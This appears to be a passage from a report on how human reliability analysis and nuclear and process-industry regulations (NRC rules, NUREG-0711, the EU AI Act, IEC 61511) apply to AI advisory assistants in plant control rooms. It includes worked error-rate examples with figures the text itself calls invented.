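Bye's contrast between 94 per cent accuracy and failure rates of around one in a million is therefore a fair warning, but the two figures count different things. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it includes harmless errors. A failure rate for a safety system counts how often it fails to do its job, either per year or each time the plant needs it. Getting from one to the other takes several more steps, here with invented figures:

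| Step | Result per year |
|---|---|
| The assistant makes a recommendation in 10 incidents a year | 10 |
| 1.2% are wrong and get past the crew | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100 of those would be dangerous | 0.0012 |
| Automatic protection fails in 1 in 1,000 of those | 0.0000012 |

The yearly risk from an assistant's advice can therefore be about one in a million even if the assistant is wrong 6 per cent of the time. Nearly all the safety comes from the last two steps. If the wrong advice is to switch off the automatic protection, the last step no longer applies and the risk is a thousand times higher.

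Human reliability analysts also have to ask whether the crew would have done better alone. Suppose a crew misdiagnoses a certain fault 1 per cent of the time without the assistant, 0.5 per cent with correct advice and 20 per cent with wrong advice. With an assistant that is wrong in 6 per cent of cases, the overall rate is:

0.94 × 0.005 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.0167, or about 1.7 per cent

The assistant helps in 94 cases out of 100 but still makes the crew's average performance worse. For the crew to perform at least as well with the assistant as without it, the assistant would have to be wrong in no more than about 2.6 per cent of cases.

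Bye thinks that most modern methods of human reliability analysis can handle crews with AI, because they start from the person's role rather than the technology. That seems right for the crew's part of the calculation, but the assistant's part is harder. In a 2024 paper, three national regulators wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", according to FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use*. A plant can count the assistant's errors on recorded incidents, but the next incident may not resemble them. Analysts should therefore repeat the calculation for several error rates. In this example, an assistant that is wrong 1 per cent of the time lowers the crew's rate to 0.7 per cent, and one that is wrong 20 per cent of the time raises it to 4.4 per cent.

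### The nuclear rules in December 2026

The US regulator, the NRC, has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website since an executive order of September 2026. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms cover the same technologies.

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in 2024 and found them generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps. Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors engineering among the gaps. The agency's project plan allowed for new guidance, and possibly new rules, in the 2026 and 2027 fiscal years. In September 2026, officials said a new AI strategy was months away, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

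Until then, a US plant has to work with general rules. The main one for changes to an operating plant is 10 CFR 50.59. It lets a plant make a change without asking the NRC first, unless the change alters the plant's technical specifications or meets one of eight criteria. One criterion is a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions. A plant that can't estimate how often its assistant will mislead a crew may find it hard to argue that the increase is minimal.

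In July 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing that would update change control. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency was aiming for a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. In October the agency completed its first major reactor rule under the same reform order, on data from demonstration reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

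New commercial reactors can use Part 53, which the NRC finalised in 2026. It requires designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people's work supports safety. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, by two NRC psychologists (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), explains that the depth of review depends on how novel a design is and how much its safety relies on people. An AI adviser for emergencies would score high on both. In January, the NRC also updated its criteria for displays and alarms in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026).

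NUREG-0711 comes closest to covering an AI assistant. It requires the simulator to present the same data as the plant, and it requires crews to learn how their displays can fail. But its validation chapter has no criterion for judging whether a sentence written by software follows from the readings it cites.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), uses a control-room decision aid as an example. According to the paper, no specific standards exist for such an aid. The plant would be expected to find the nearest standards, identify where they don't fit and deal with the remaining risk, perhaps with conventional systems.

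The paper also sorts AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the software acts. Where a failure could seriously affect safety, the paper separates systems whose output people can check before acting from systems whose output may take too long to check. An assistant could move from the first group to the second during an incident as the time for checking runs out. The paper calls for "a robust verification process" for the first group but doesn't specify what it should contain.

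It is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and approval in one of the three countries doesn't guarantee approval in another. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* isn't binding on plants either. It belongs to a series of technical reports on good practice, separate from the agency's safety standards.

### The EU AI Act

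Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. The article also lists automation bias as something they should stay aware of. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. An assistant that advises a nuclear crew in an emergency could well count as such a component, while a refinery's assistant is less clearly covered.

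The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for this group of uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Plants should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

Bye asks when human oversight can be considered fulfilled, and Article 14 doesn't answer that. It doesn't set the share of errors that the overseer must catch or a method for checking evidence. It requires two people to verify a result separately only when a system identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces.

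### Process plants

IEC 61511 is the international standard for the automatic shutdown systems of process plants. It requires engineers to show how much each protective layer reduces the risk, and that a single failure won't disable several layers. An operator who responds to an alarm from the ordinary control system can count as a layer, but the plant may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for that layer. An assistant that interprets the alarm becomes part of the layer. If it makes the operator miss more than one dangerous event in ten, the plant can no longer claim a tenfold reduction.

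The standard has no test for an AI-written diagnosis. The 2010 edition of its parent standard, IEC 61508, recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at every safety level except the lowest.

The alarm standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, require plants to document the reason for each alarm and the response to it, and to control any changes. If an assistant hides alarms or alters their priority, the plant has to manage that like any other change to the alarm system. But the standards offer no way to judge an assistant's written explanation of what caused the alarms. U.S. process safety rules also require plants that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals to review changes in technology or procedures beforehand, and to train the affected operators.

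A board operator at a process plant often works alone, which makes trials simpler to arrange than at a nuclear plant. Ten board operators can each complete an independent first trial, whereas ten reactor operators might form only three or four crews. However, many sites lack a full simulator of their own process, and results from another plant's simulator may not apply.

### What to give the regulator

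The NRC does not accept a submission that only promises to work out the detailed test method later, so a plant should submit the scenarios, the planted errors, the measures and the limits for passing. The rules don't specify how to test the assistant's evidence, so the plant also has to propose its own test. For example, engineers could trace every claim in a sample of recommendations back to an instrument or document, and report separately how many claims had no source, an outdated source or a source that didn't support them.

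NUREG-0711 also asks for a statement of the trial's limits. One example it gives is that a simulator doesn't reproduce the conflict between production and safety. Rejecting an assistant's advice has no consequences in a simulator, but at the plant it may mean an unnecessary shutdown that the supervisor has to explain to managers.
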